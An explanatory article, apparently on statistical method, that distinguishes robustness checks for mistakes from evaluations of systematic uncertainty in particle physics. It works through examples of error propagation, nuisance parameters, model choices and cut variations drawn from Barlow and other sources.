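# Robustness checks and systematic uncertainty: telling a check for mistakes from an estimate of uncertainty

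## What is the difference between an error, an uncertainty and a mistake?

A robustness check is a rerun of a data analysis with one thing changed, done to find out whether the researchers have made a mistake. A systematic uncertainty is the part of a result's error bar that comes from imperfect knowledge of the apparatus, the method or some outside input, rather than from limited data. Researchers estimate many systematic uncertainties with the same kind of rerun, so the two are easy to confuse. Particle physicists have written about the confusion most explicitly, but it also comes up in social science, the philosophy of measurement and the testing of AI models.

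Suppose a physicist wants to know how often a particle decays in a certain way. The detector records the decay products, a program calculates the mass of the particle they came from, and a selection cut keeps only the events whose mass falls inside a chosen window. This is the nominal analysis, the one whose result goes into the paper, and it gives 12.1 ± 0.5 in arbitrary units. The physicist then moves the window slightly and reruns the analysis, which now gives 12.3. A rerun with one thing changed is called a variation.

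How to treat the 0.2 depends on why the physicist moved the window. Suppose the detector's energy scale is uncertain by one per cent, and the physicist moved the window by the matching amount to imitate that uncertainty. The 0.2 then shows how far an imperfectly known input could shift the result, so it belongs in the error. If the error did not already cover the energy scale, it grows from 0.5 to about 0.54. A variation with this purpose is an uncertainty evaluation. If the physicist instead moved the window by an arbitrary amount to see whether the selection was working properly, the variation is a check. The result should then change only slightly, as a few events enter and leave the sample. If the shift is no bigger than this expected change, the reported error stays at 0.5. Roger Barlow draws this contrast with the same kind of mass cut in *Systematic Errors* (2002), a paper that much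 of this subject goes back to.

Worse, the shift of 0.2 may be more than chance allows and the selection may have a bug, which a slightly wider error bar would not fix. So how the analyst interprets one small shift can determine the size of the reported error, and occasionally whether the result is right. Whether the analyst expects an effect and whether there is a definite amount by which to make the change usually settle the interpretation, but these questions only make sense once "error", "uncertainty" and "mistake" are defined.

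### Two senses of "error"

In everyday English, an error is a mistake. Statisticians keep that sense in phrases such as "Type I error", the rejection of a true hypothesis, but they also use the word for the difference between a measured value and the ideal value. When physicists write "error bar" or "the error on the result", they usually mean an uncertainty instead, a statement of how far off the result could reasonably be. Early texts called this the "probable error", and later writers dropped "probable".

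Barlow shows the two senses side by side with eight measurements of the same quantity. From smallest to largest, they are:

1.21, 1.22, 1.23, 1.24, 1.25, 1.25, 1.27, 1.52

Seven of the readings scatter a little around 1.24. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the mean (more exactly, the square root of the average squared distance). For these seven it is about 0.02. Nobody made a mistake to produce this scatter, and the experimenter can use it to judge how far to trust a single reading or the average of several. The reading of 1.52 lies about fourteen standard deviations from the mean of the other seven, which is too far to put down to chance.

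Statistics can therefore flag the odd value, but it cannot determine what to do next. Someone may have swapped two digits while copying down 1.25. The apparatus may still have been warming up. The reading may be the first sign of a real, unforeseen effect, or it may be correct and the other seven wrong. Choosing among these explanations takes experience, common sense and usually checking the logbook.

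Keeping the 1.52 and relying on a larger error bar to cover it is a bad way to avoid the choice. The seven good readings average 1.239 ± 0.008, and including the eighth changes this to 1.27 ± 0.04. If the 1.52 was a copying slip, the experimenter has shifted the result and lost most of its precision because of a mistake that a minute with the logbook would have fixed. If it came from a real effect, the new average represents neither the ordinary readings nor the unusual one.

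*Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019), a set of lecture notes for doctoral students, gives a more everyday example, in which a voltmeter accurate to 0.1 V measures a true potential of 12.3 V. Readings of 12.4 V and 12.5 V are fine, but a reading of 124 V is a mistake.

### Orear's definition and Bevington's

The term "systematic error" has the same ambiguity, but it is harder to spot. A systematic effect is an influence that acts on all the measurements in the same way, such as a detector that misses a certain fraction of the particles passing through it, or a background of unrelated events that mimic the ones of interest.

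In *Notes on Statistics for Physicists, Revised*, a revision of his 1958 lectures, the Cornell physicist Jay Orear (1982) distinguishes a systematic effect from the uncertainty in its size. He lists effects such as background, selection bias and the time a counter needs to recover between signals, and reserves "systematic error" for "the uncertainty in the estimation of such a systematic effect". He adds that physicists often estimate these effects in separate experiments built for the purpose, then use both the estimate and its error in the main analysis.

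Bevington's 1969 textbook on data analysis, which Barlow quotes alongside Orear, has a different answer: "reproducible inaccuracy introduced by faulty equipment, calibration or technique".

Barlow argues that nobody can consistently accept both definitions, though a working physicist would probably agree with either one. The word "faulty" shows that Bevington is describing a mistake. Orear's definition involves no fault, since even a careful team with excellent equipment knows its detector's efficiency only to within some margin. For example, an instrument might measure a particle's energy E from a recorded signal D through the formula E = αD + β. The calibration constants α and β come from earlier tests and have error bars of their own. Any inaccuracy in them is the same for every measurement, so their uncertainty is a systematic error in Orear's sense. A program that drops every digit after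 the decimal point instead of rounding has a systematic error in Bevington's sense. It reproducibly makes numbers too low, by half a unit on average, and the error can be removed by correcting the program.

In *Systematics*, slides for a 2025 statistics school, Barlow (2025) says bluntly that Orear is right to use "systematic error" for an uncertainty and Bevington is wrong to use it for a mistake. That may be too strong, since a definition is a convention and conventions are not exactly true or false. The 2002 paper argues more modestly, and more convincingly, that "systematic error" should mean an uncertainty because physicists already use "random error" that way. This meaning is also more practical, because an uncertainty has a size that can go into a formula, while an undiscovered mistake has no known size and a discovered one should be removed before publication. Barlow would ideally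 drop "systematic error" altogether but thinks this unrealistic. "Systematic uncertainty" for Orear's meaning and "mistake" for Bevington's are at least unambiguous.

Specialists disagree even about how to define "uncertainty". Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that nothing in nature fixes the term's meaning, so measurement specialists have to choose one. They want to keep defining it as a mathematical quantity and oppose a proposal to define it as doubt about the true value. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the international vocabulary of measurement. According to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026), its two working groups could not agree on a definition, and the latest draft vocabulary keeps the older, mathematical one. The dispute matters little for telling checks from uncertainty evaluations, because both sides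 put a number on the uncertainty.

### The steel ruler

A steel ruler illustrates the difference, in an example that Barlow takes from Bevington and improves. The maker calibrated the ruler at 15 °C, but the experimenter uses it in a warmer laboratory. The steel has expanded, so the marks sit slightly too far apart and every length reads slightly too short. Steel expands by about 12 parts in a million per degree, so at 25 °C a one-metre length reads about 0.12 mm short.

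If the experimenter knows how much steel expands and knows both temperatures, there is no difficulty. The correction is 0.12 mm, the experimenter adds it, and the bias is gone. There is a systematic effect but no systematic uncertainty. (Real thermometers are imperfect, so in practice a very small one remains.)

If the experimenter never thinks about expansion, the same 0.12 mm is a mistake. The experimenter cannot include it in the error bar, because they do not suspect it exists. The best hope is that some check gives an odd result and prompts somebody to think of the temperature.

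In the remaining case, the experimenter knows about expansion but forgot to write down the temperature, and knows only that the room was at 25 ± 3 °C. The correction is then 0.12 ± 0.04 mm. The experimenter applies the 0.12 mm correction and includes the 0.04 mm, which is a systematic uncertainty in the proper sense, in the error on the result.

The steel behaves the same way in every case, and only the experimenter's knowledge and response differ. For this reason, Barlow objects to treating "bias" and "systematic error" as synonyms. A known bias calls for a correction, while nobody can do anything about an unsuspected one. A systematic uncertainty arises only when the experimenter knows that a bias exists but not its exact size. The labels can therefore change. When the experimenter remembers that steel expands, the mistake becomes a correction, possibly with an uncertainty attached.

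### Combining errors

Physicists usually report the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In a result such as 12.1 ± 0.3 ± 0.4, the 0.3 is the statistical error and the 0.4 is the systematic uncertainty. The statistical error comes from using a finite random sample. Another run of the same experiment would record different events and give a slightly different answer, and 0.3 is the standard deviation of those answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent fall within one standard deviation of the centre.

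To get a single figure, physicists add the two in quadrature, which means taking the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5

12.1 ± 0.3 ± 0.4 is the same result as 12.1 ± 0.5. The total error is less than 0.7, their sum, because the two errors are independent and will sometimes partly cancel. Systematic errors obey the same rules as any other errors. Slides for an earlier course, *HCPSS Statistics Lectures 2010* (Barlow, 2010), list a textbook's advice to add them linearly among the "persistent myths".

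Why bother to print both numbers, then? One reason is that they show whether collecting more data would be worthwhile. Barlow considers the other reason more important: results often share a systematic uncertainty, and anyone combining them needs to know how much is shared. Errors that tend to go up and down together are correlated. The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how closely they do so, from 0 for errors with no linear relation to 1 for errors that move in perfect step. The error on the difference between two results then follows from

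σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

and for their sum the last term is added instead of subtracted.

In Barlow's example, one experiment reports two quantities, 12.2 ± 0.3 and 17.1 ± 0.4, with a further ± 0.5 common to both. The total errors are 0.58 and 0.64, and the correlation coefficient ρ is about 0.67. In the difference, 4.9, the common part cancels and the error is only 0.5. In the sum, 29.3, the common part counts twice and the error is 1.1. Ignoring the correlation would give an error of 0.87 for both, which is too large for the difference and too small for the sum.

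Shared data have a similar effect. When two analyses use the same events, a chance fluctuation in the sample shifts both answers in the same direction, so the answers should agree much more closely than you would expect from their separate error bars. Most checks compare analyses that share data in this way.

### What more data cannot do

A statistical error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Four times as many events would cut the statistical error from 0.3 to 0.15. The systematic error would stay at 0.4, so the total would fall only from 0.5 to 0.43. A hundred times as many events would still leave the total at 0.40.

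Repeating a measurement does not reduce a systematic uncertainty when the same unknown shift enters every measurement. If a detector catches 50 per cent of the decays and the physicist believes the figure to be 52 per cent, the corrected count comes out about four per cent too low. The shortfall is the same with a thousand decays or a million, and averaging many such measurements does not reduce it. To reduce the systematic uncertainty, the physicist has to learn more about the detector's efficiency, perhaps from a larger calibration sample.

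For much the same reason, the data may give no sign that anything is wrong. The standard test of whether a model fits the data is chi-squared. To calculate it, one divides the distance between each measurement and the model by the expected error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. In a good fit, the total should be close to the number of points minus the number of quantities that the fit adjusted. If the instrument has a specified error of 0.02, fitting the seven good readings with a single constant gives a chi-squared of 6.2, where a good fit should give about 6. Including the 1.52 raises it to about 180, where 7 would be normal, so the problem is obvious. But if the 1.52 is left out and a badly set zero on the instrument adds 0.1 to each of the seven readings, the answer is wrong by five times the instrument's error, and chi-squared is still 6.2 because the fitted constant has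 moved up with the readings.

Barlow argues that the data offer no way to estimate a systematic uncertainty shared by every data point, so a chi-squared test cannot check it. A systematic effect that alters the shape of the data, such as an efficiency that drops at high energy, may well produce a poor fit. Orear describes a case in which the main experiment can measure the effect, because an unwanted background is spread evenly while the particles of interest cluster around one value. But a shift common to every point leaves no such trace, so its possible size has to be estimated from a calibration, a separate experiment, or the judgement of someone who knows the equipment.

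## How is a systematic uncertainty worked out?

Once an analyst knows how uncertain an input is, they must work out how far that uncertainty could shift the result. The method depends on the kind of input. In the lecture notes for doctoral students, Barlow separates numbers in a formula, settings in a simulation, and choices between models.

### Numbers in a formula

A branching ratio is the fraction of a particle's decays that go a particular way. If an experiment finds N such decays among N_T particles, and detects each one with efficiency η, the branching ratio is

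B = N/(ηN_T)

Suppose N = 400, N_T = 100,000 and η = 0.50 ± 0.02, with a negligible error on N_T. Then B is 0.0080, or 0.80 per cent. To find its error, the analyst uses the ordinary formula for combining errors. For a quantity f that depends on two independent inputs x and y, this is

σ_f² = (∂f/∂x)²σ_x² + (∂f/∂y)²σ_y²

The derivative ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes with x, so each term is the square of the shift that one input's error would produce. When f is a simple product or quotient, the formula reduces to adding the fractional errors in quadrature. A count of 400 random events has a statistical error of about √400 = 20, or 5 per cent, and the efficiency is uncertain by 4 per cent. The result is therefore 0.80 ± 0.04 ± 0.03 per cent, and the total error is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 per cent of the result, or about 0.05 percentage points.

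The shortcut with fractional errors does not work when the formula contains a subtraction, and most real analyses subtract a background. Sinervo (2003), in *Definition and Treatment of Systematic Uncertainties in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics*, describes a measurement of how often proton–antiproton collisions produce a W boson. The CDF collaboration at Fermilab counted 38,628 candidates and estimated that 1344 ± 672 of them came from the main background (leaving aside a smaller statistical error). The 672 is half of the background but only 1.8 per cent of the events that remain after the subtraction, so it contributes 1.8 per cent to the error on the result. Sinervo's printed formula divides the 672 by the background instead. This must be a slip, because it would give an error of 50 per cent, and CDF reported a total systematic uncertainty of about 7 per cent.

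When two inputs x and y are correlated, the variance of the result f includes the extra term 2ρ(∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂y)σ_xσ_y. Barlow gives the example of a cylinder with a radius of 123 ± 2 mm and a height of 456 ± 3 mm. Dividing its calculated volume by its calculated surface area gives 48.4 mm. Treating the volume and area as independent gives an error of 1.9 mm. But both depend on the same measured radius, and including their correlation reduces the error to 0.6 mm.

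### Settings inside a simulation

Often there is no formula to differentiate. Physicists usually estimate efficiencies by simulating collisions, and the simulation has its own settings, such as the polarisation of the particles. One such setting, a, has a best value a₀ and an uncertainty σ_a. The analyst simulates events at a₀, runs the whole analysis, and reports the result, R(a₀). Then they repeat this at a₀ + σ_a and a₀ − σ_a, and take the size of the shift in the result as the error.

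Suppose the three runs give 12.10 at the best value, 12.26 above it and 11.96 below. The slope of the result, R′, is the difference between the outer runs divided by 2σ_a. The error is σ_a times this slope, so it is half that difference, or 0.15. Barlow points out in the 2002 paper that moving a by exactly one standard deviation is only a convenience. If the result changes linearly with a, the analyst could instead move a by 2σ_a and halve the shifts.

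If the upward shift is 0.25 and the downward one 0.05, the line is not straight. The analyst can then run more points or, reluctantly, quote different errors in the two directions. The analyst can also draw many values of a at random from its bell curve and use the spread of the results. When several settings are uncertain and independent, analysts usually vary each in turn and add the resulting errors in quadrature.

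Sometimes an equivalent change takes less work. For example, moving a mass window instead of the energy scale means rerunning only the last stage of the analysis, though both edges of the window have to move together.

### Choices between models

A choice between two simulation programs, or two theories of the background, has no σ_a, because there is no parameter to shift by one standard deviation. Barlow gives a formula for each of four situations. In the table, R₁ and R₂ are the results from two models, and D is the absolute difference between those results. The examples use results of 12.1 and 12.5.

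| Situation | What to quote | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One preferred model and one alternative | R₁ ± D | 12.1 ± 0.4 |
| Two models of equal standing | (R₁ + R₂)/2 ± D/√2 | 12.3 ± 0.28 |
| N models of equal standing | mean ± √[N/(N − 1) × (mean of the squares − square of the mean)] | 12.27 ± 0.21, with a third model at 12.2 |
| Two extreme models | (R₁ + R₂)/2 ± D/√12 | 12.3 ± 0.12 |

The formula for N models is the usual estimate of a standard deviation from a sample, and with N = 2 it gives D/√2. Dividing by √12 assumes that the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between the two extremes, since a flat distribution of width D has a standard deviation of D/√12. Sinervo mentions D/2 as another common choice, which its users defend as a deliberate overestimate.

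The same two results can therefore produce an error of 0.12 or 0.4, depending on what the analyst believes about the models. Barlow calls the formulas "ballpark estimates" and advises against relying on them too heavily. A large difference between models is a problem in itself, and it is better to find out why they differ than to choose a divisor. The formulas also don't apply when an analyst swaps one fitting function for another purely as a check.

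### Where the size of the variation comes from

The ±σ method needs a value for σ_a, which rerunning the analysis cannot supply. Often the value comes from a separate calibration. Physicists place a calorimeter, a device that measures particle energies, in a test beam, or they measure a magnet's field directly, and use the error on that calibration as σ_a. In other cases σ_a can be obtained from the main data. For instance, an analyst can estimate the background under a peak by counting events in the sidebands, the regions on either side of it. Sometimes σ_a is an expert's judgement. A theorist may think a calculation is accurate to within 5 per cent, or an experimenter may be confident that the calibration drifted by no more than 2 per cent during the run.

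The meaning of "one standard deviation" is not obvious for a quantity that never varies. Barlow's example is a resistor labelled 100 ± 10 Ω. The one in the circuit may always be 106 Ω, but it came from a drawer of resistors with a spread of values, and the ± 10 describes that spread. A theoretical calculation has no such spread, because repeating it gives the same answer every time. If theorists have calculated a collision rate to third order in the fine-structure constant α (about 1/137), the answer will be slightly wrong, and an error of a few times α⁴ would be a sensible guess. But the guess expresses a degree of belief, which makes it a Bayesian probability rather than a frequency. Barlow excuses this when the guess is a small part of the total error, as it usually is.

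Sinervo sorts systematic uncertainties into three classes, partly according to how well other data can constrain them.

Class 1 uncertainties are those that another measurement constrains, to a degree limited by the size of that measurement's sample. CDF used a sample of Z bosons to estimate the fraction of W bosons it would accept, so a larger Z sample would have reduced the uncertainty. Sinervo recommends reporting class 1 uncertainties as statistical and says they are not correlated with independent measurements, which is true only if those measurements do not rely on the same Z sample.

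Class 2 uncertainties come from assumptions in the measurement or from poorly understood features of the data. CDF's background estimate assumed that, in background events, the amount of other energy around the apparent electron was unrelated to the amount of energy that seemed to be missing. The collaboration could not verify this precisely, so it moved the cut on the surrounding energy from 0.3 up to 0.8 and used the resulting change in the estimate to arrive at the ± 672. More data would not necessarily reduce this kind of uncertainty.

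Class 3 uncertainties come from the theory that researchers use to interpret a measurement. Sinervo's example is the Boomerang experiment, which mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. To estimate the universe's age, the collaboration compared the map with 6.4 million combinations of six cosmological parameters, and the result depended partly on what they assumed about those parameters beforehand. Bailey (2018), in *Not Normal*, gives a simpler example. Physicists can find the proton's radius from a small energy shift in muonic hydrogen, but the calculation requires more than 20 theoretical corrections. Each is a possible source of uncertainty in the radius, even if the measurement of the shift is perfect.

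### Nuisance parameters

An input such as an efficiency or an energy scale is a nuisance parameter: the analyst has no interest in its value but needs it to get at the quantity of interest. Instead of shifting it by hand, the analyst can include it in the fit. The starting point is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, treated as a function of the unknown parameters. With φ for the quantity of interest and ν for the nuisance parameter,

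L(φ, ν) = P(main data; φ, ν) × G(calibration; ν)

The factor G, called a constraint term, makes values of ν less likely the further they are from the calibrated value. A constraint term is easy to justify when it is based on a real calibration. *Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015) urges care in writing one for a theoretical uncertainty, which is not statistical.

Profiling removes ν by maximising the likelihood over ν at each value of φ. This gives a curve in φ alone. Its peak gives the estimate, and the points where the logarithm of the likelihood is one half below its maximum give the error. The curve is wider than it would be with ν fixed, because varying ν can make other values of φ fit better.

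Marginalising removes ν by averaging over a prior, a probability distribution the analyst chooses to express what they believe about ν. This is convenient when there are many nuisance parameters, but it is strictly Bayesian and the answer depends on the prior. Barlow's 2002 paper gives the example of an experiment that observes three events when the expected number is five, with a sensitivity uncertain by 10 per cent. If the analyst assumes a bell curve for the sensitivity, the probability of three or fewer events is 27.2 per cent. Assuming a bell curve for one divided by the sensitivity, which seems just as reasonable, gives 26.6 per cent. The difference is small here, but trying more than one prior is an easy precaution.

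Van Dyk and Lyons (2023), in *How to Incorporate Systematic Effects into Parameter Determination*, compare the errors from a full fit and the ±σ method for the gradient of a straight particle track. Detectors at x = 3, 4 and 5 each measure the track's height with an error of 1. The nuisance parameter is the height at x = 0, which a fourth detector measures with error σ₀. Raising that height by 1 lowers the best-fit gradient by 0.24, so the ±σ method gives a systematic uncertainty of 0.24σ₀. The full fit uses all four points together.

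| Error on the extra point, σ₀ | Systematic uncertainty, ±σ method | Systematic uncertainty, full fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.56 |

(These figures follow from the paper's formulas. Its own table seems to list squared total errors, although the heading calls them systematic.)

The methods agree when the calibration is good, but the ±σ method gives an absurd answer when it is poor. The three main detectors alone would give a systematic uncertainty of 0.69, yet at σ₀ = 4 the ±σ method gives a larger one, as if adding the extra detector had made the measurement worse. This happens because the method never uses the main data to constrain the nuisance parameter. It also leaves the central value unchanged, even when the calibration would have shifted it.

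Van Dyk and Lyons conclude that analysts should use the full fit when they can. The simpler method gives a larger error, but they see a case for it when the input is very complicated, such as the description of how quarks and gluons behave inside a proton, or when the analyst does not trust the model enough to let one part of it correct another.

### Noise in the estimated shift

Simulated samples are finite, so the shift from a₀ to a₀ + σ_a is partly chance. Experimenters often make this worse by simulating many events at the central value and far fewer at the shifted ones. Suppose the shift is 0.15 and chance alone gives it an error of 0.05. There are three proposals for the systematic uncertainty:

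- add the noise in quadrature, √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.158;
- subtract it in quadrature, √(0.15² − 0.05²) = 0.141;
- leave it alone, and quote 0.15.

There is an argument for subtracting the noise, although adding it seems natural because it is one more thing the analyst does not know. Errors combine through their squares, and noise makes the square of the estimated shift too large on average. If the true shift is zero, for example, the estimated shift will almost never be exactly zero, so its square will almost always be positive.

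Barlow tests the two arguments on a puzzle. Someone picks a whole number x, adds or subtracts 1 at random, and reveals only the answer, y. The task is to find the best estimate of x². If y is 5, then x was 4 or 6, so x² was 16 or 36. The average is 26, one more than y², which suggests adding 1 to y². But if we start from x = 5, then y is 4 or 6 and the average of y² is 26, one more than x², which suggests subtracting 1 from y².

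The argument for adding assumes that every whole number, however large, is equally likely, so 4 is as likely as 6. Nobody believes that about a systematic shift. If large values are even slightly less likely than small ones, a y of 5 is more likely to have come from 4 than from 6, and the argument for adding fails. Subtraction is technically correct, in that it is right on average over many repetitions.

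In a single analysis, though, subtracting the noise can give a ridiculous result. If the shift is 0.05 and its noise is 0.10, the squared uncertainty is 0.0025 − 0.01 = −0.0075. The analyst would have reduced the total error by investigating a possible problem, and a noisier simulation would have reduced it more. Barlow doubts that any referee would accept this and recommends not subtracting the noise. If the noise is small, the correction hardly matters, as in the first set of numbers. If it is large, the analyst should simulate more events. Barlow repeats the advice in the 2025 slides.

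Simulating more events is essential when there are many settings. If twenty settings have no effect but each shift has a noise of 0.10, adding the shifts in quadrature would typically contribute a spurious 0.45 or so to the error.

Noise can also make an estimated uncertainty too small. In *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples*, Alexe, Bendavid and colleagues (2024) studied profile-likelihood fits to many-bin data, using predictions from finite simulations. The usual approximations produced intervals that contained the true value less often than they should, and the effect was always in that direction. This could happen even when every bin seemed to have plenty of real and simulated events.

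### Settings that interact

Varying one setting at a time can miss part of the uncertainty. Linnemann (2007) explains in *A pitfall in estimating contributions of systematic errors* that the effect of one setting on the result may depend on the value of another, even if the two settings are statistically independent (knowing one gives no information about the other). Statisticians call this dependence an interaction.

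In the extreme case, the result shifts by xy, where x and y are the distances of two settings from their best values, with uncertainties a and b. If the analyst moves x to a and leaves y at 0, the result shifts by a × 0 = 0. Moving y alone also produces no shift, so the usual recipe gives a systematic uncertainty of zero. But both settings are probably a little off at the same time. If they are independent, the average of x²y² is a²b², so the true uncertainty is ab.

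A more typical result would have ordinary effects as well. Suppose that it is

R = 12.1 + 0.3u + 0.2v + 0.3uv

where u and v measure each setting's distance from its best value in standard deviations. Varying one at a time gives √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. The true figure is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.47.

To find the missing part, the analyst has to change both settings in the same run. Linnemann, in the written version of the talk in CERN's *PHYSTAT LHC Workshop on Statistical Issues for LHC Physics* (2008), recommends a pattern from the statistical theory of experimental design, with one run for each of the four combinations of settings up or down. In this example, the results are 12.9 with both settings up, 11.9 with only u up, 11.7 with only v up, and 11.9 with both down. Adding the results of the two runs in which the settings move the same way, subtracting the other two, and dividing by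 four gives the size of the interaction, (12.9 + 11.9 − 11.9 − 11.7)/4 = 0.3.

Barlow had earlier written that particle physicists did not need experimental design, because the uncontrollable effects it deals with were not a problem for them. Linnemann's reply is strong. Analysts already run both +σ and −σ partly to check for curvature, meaning terms in x². Terms in xy are of the same order, so there is no good reason to check for one and ignore the other. However, the four corner runs cannot detect curvature without extra points, and varying one setting at a time is simpler and works well when the effects are nearly linear. Barlow's 2025 slides still give this method as the standard one.

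In *Efficient Estimation of Unfactorizable Systematic Uncertainties*, Romero, Cranmer and Whiteson (2025) show how an interaction can arise in an ordinary selection. They took 30,000 events, each with three jets (sprays of particles), and calculated the fraction that passed a cut on missing energy (an imbalance in the jets' momentum). Changing the energy scale of only the leading jet, or of only the other two, upsets the balance, but changing all three by the same factor largely preserves it. A prediction from 49 samples with only one scale changed at a time put the highest fraction at the centre, but the high values actually lay along a diagonal. A more flexible model, using the same number of samples that could be placed anywhere, had a much smaller error.

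The test varied the energy scales by up to 50 per cent, far more than their usual uncertainty of a few per cent. It therefore shows that a simple cut can produce interactions, but not that they are large in a typical analysis. A few runs with two settings shifted together by one standard deviation would show whether they are large in a particular analysis.

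## How can you tell whether a rerun is a check or an uncertainty evaluation?

Estimating a systematic uncertainty and hunting for a mistake can look identical from the outside. In both, the analyst changes something, reruns the analysis and notes how far the result moved. Barlow gives doctoral students two questions for telling them apart:

1. Do you expect to see an effect?
2. Do you know clearly how much to vary the input by?

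If both answers are yes, the variation is an uncertainty evaluation. If both are no, it is a check.

"Effect" here means a change in the final result, after the analyst has redone every correction that depends on the thing varied. Loosening a selection cut raises the raw count, but Barlow explains in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* that the result should hardly change, because the looser cut also has a higher efficiency and a higher background, and the analyst corrects for both. Suppose the nominal cut keeps 480 events, about 80 of them background, with an efficiency of 0.50. The number of decays is (480 − 80)/0.50 = 800. A looser cut keeps 606 events, about 152 of them background, with an efficiency of 0.56, which gives 811. The count has risen by 26 per cent and the result by just over 1 per cent. The analyst expected no effect on the result, and the small change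 comes from the extra events.

It is best to answer both questions before the rerun, because after seeing a shift it is easy to find a reason to have expected it. It is also easy to skip the questions entirely. In a lecture to physicists on the Belle II experiment, Yabsley (2023) imagined a student six months from submitting a thesis who takes the systematic uncertainties from a supervisor's standard list and has never seen a paper published that left any of them out. The list may be sound, but the student has no way to classify a variation that isn't on it.

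### One cut, two meanings

Barlow's example of a complicated case is a trigger with an uncertain energy scale. A trigger is the fast electronics and software that select which collisions to record. Suppose it records collisions with an energy above 20 GeV, and the energy scale is uncertain by 1 per cent. The real threshold could then be 20.2 or 19.8 GeV, and the analyst would have been using the wrong efficiency.

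As with the mass window, moving the cut may be simpler than rescaling all the energies in the simulation. The analyst leaves the recorded data unchanged, moves the cut in the simulation to 20.2 GeV and recalculates the efficiency. Suppose the data contain 10,000 events and the efficiency falls from 0.80 to 0.79. The corrected number of collisions rises from 12,500 to about 12,660, so the energy scale contributes an error of about 1.3 per cent. The analyst expected the result to change, and the calibration determined how far to move the cut.

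Now suppose the analyst raises the cut to 22 GeV in both the data and the simulation, with no reason for choosing 22 over 21 or 23. The count falls to 8,760, the efficiency falls to 0.70, and the corrected number is 12,514. The two changes should cancel, and they very nearly do. This rerun checks whether the simulation describes the efficiency properly at energies near the threshold.

A calibration error is a mismatch between the data and the simulation, so the analyst imitates one by moving the cut in only one of them. To test the efficiency correction, the analyst moves the cut in both. If the analyst tried to imitate a calibration error by moving the cut to 20.2 GeV in both, the shift would be the right size, but the result would barely change and the energy scale would wrongly appear to contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty.

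Barlow says it is correct to vary calibration constants by their errors and count the resulting shifts as systematic uncertainty, but "nonsense" to do the same with arbitrary changes to a cut.

Porter, in *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, describes a similar rule at BaBar, a collaboration of about 600 physicists who studied B mesons at the SLAC laboratory in California. BaBar used the name "blind check" for a test for mistakes. Nobody anticipates a correction, and a test that passes adds nothing to the systematic error. Porter's example is to divide the data into an earlier and a later part and compare the results. An "educated check" measures a bias or a correction. It can change the quoted result, and it does contribute to the systematic error. The example here is the extent to which a calculated efficiency depends on the model used to calculate it. (A blind check is different from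 a blind analysis, in which physicists hide the result from themselves until they have settled the method. BaBar did that too.)

BaBar's rule is close to Barlow's first question but has no equivalent of the second. Model dependence counts as an educated check even though a model has no standard deviation to shift it by.

### Six common variations

Barlow lists all the variations in the table below as checks. That is normally what they are, but any of them can lead to an uncertainty evaluation.

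| Variation | What makes it a check | What would make it an uncertainty evaluation | What to write down beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subsets | Every subset should give the same answer, apart from chance | Conditions such as temperature differed between subsets, and the correction for them is uncertain; the analyst then varies the correction | How to split the data, and which conditions changed |
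| Bin width | The bins are narrower than any structure in the data, so regrouping should not matter | Coarse bins blur a real variation, for example in a table of efficiencies, and the analyst can estimate by how much | The alternative widths, and the size of the smallest real feature |
| Fit range | The fitted function should hold over the whole range | An extra background of uncertain size enters near one edge; the analyst then varies its size | Where the function should hold, and the alternative ranges |
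| Selection cuts | The analyst moves the cut by an arbitrary amount in data and simulation alike, and redoes the corrections | The move imitates a calibration error of known size, in only one of the two | The new cut values, or the calibration error |
| Fit technique | Both techniques should estimate the same quantity without appreciable bias | The best available technique has a bias that the analyst knows only roughly | Which technique supplies the result, and any bias it should have |
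| Model parametrisation | Theory or earlier data support the nominal form, so extra terms should come out near zero | Several forms fit acceptably and nobody knows which is right | The list of forms, and how well a form must fit to count |

In most rows, the uncertainty evaluation varies something that underlies the original choice. An analyst can be uncertain about an efficiency because it has a true value, which a bin width does not. If changing the bins shifts the result because the efficiency varies within a bin, measuring the efficiency more finely makes more sense than trying several bin widths and quoting the spread.

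Comparing subsets of the data, such as June and July, is also a check. The difference between the two results doesn't measure the uncertainty in any input, because July's data are not an alternative description of the whole experiment. The difference may point to an uncertain input, such as a temperature correction, which the analyst can then vary.

In the row on fit techniques, even an expected difference may not belong in the error. One common way to fit a histogram is to minimise chi-squared, taking the variance in each bin to be the observed count. Barlow warns that this gives too much weight to bins that have fluctuated downwards. Suppose two bins have the same expected count, but the observed counts are 8 and 12. This chi-squared method gives a common value of 9.6, while a maximum-likelihood fit, which uses the correct distribution for random counts, gives 10. The difference of 0.4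 is expected but comes from a known defect in this chi-squared method, so the analyst should use the maximum-likelihood fit and leave the 0.4 out of the error.

### Changing the parametrisation

A parametrisation is the mathematical form an analyst chooses for something, such as a straight line or an exponential for the background under a peak. Barlow's position seems inconsistent at first. The 2002 paper and the lecture notes both list changing the parametrisation, including the order of a polynomial, among the checks. But the lecture notes also give formulas for turning a difference between models into an error, and Barlow (2020), in *Evaluating and reporting systematic uncertainties in flavour physics at the LHC*, says that differences between background functions should count as a systematic uncertainty.

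All of this is consistent if the classification depends on how much the analyst knows about the true form.

Sometimes theory supplies the form of the function being fitted. For example, the decay times of an unstable particle follow an exponential, which the detector distorts in ways that physicists can study separately. Adding another term to such a function is a check, because the analyst expects its coefficient to be close to zero. If the extra term changes the result by more than chance allows, something else is probably wrong, such as an efficiency that depends on the decay time.

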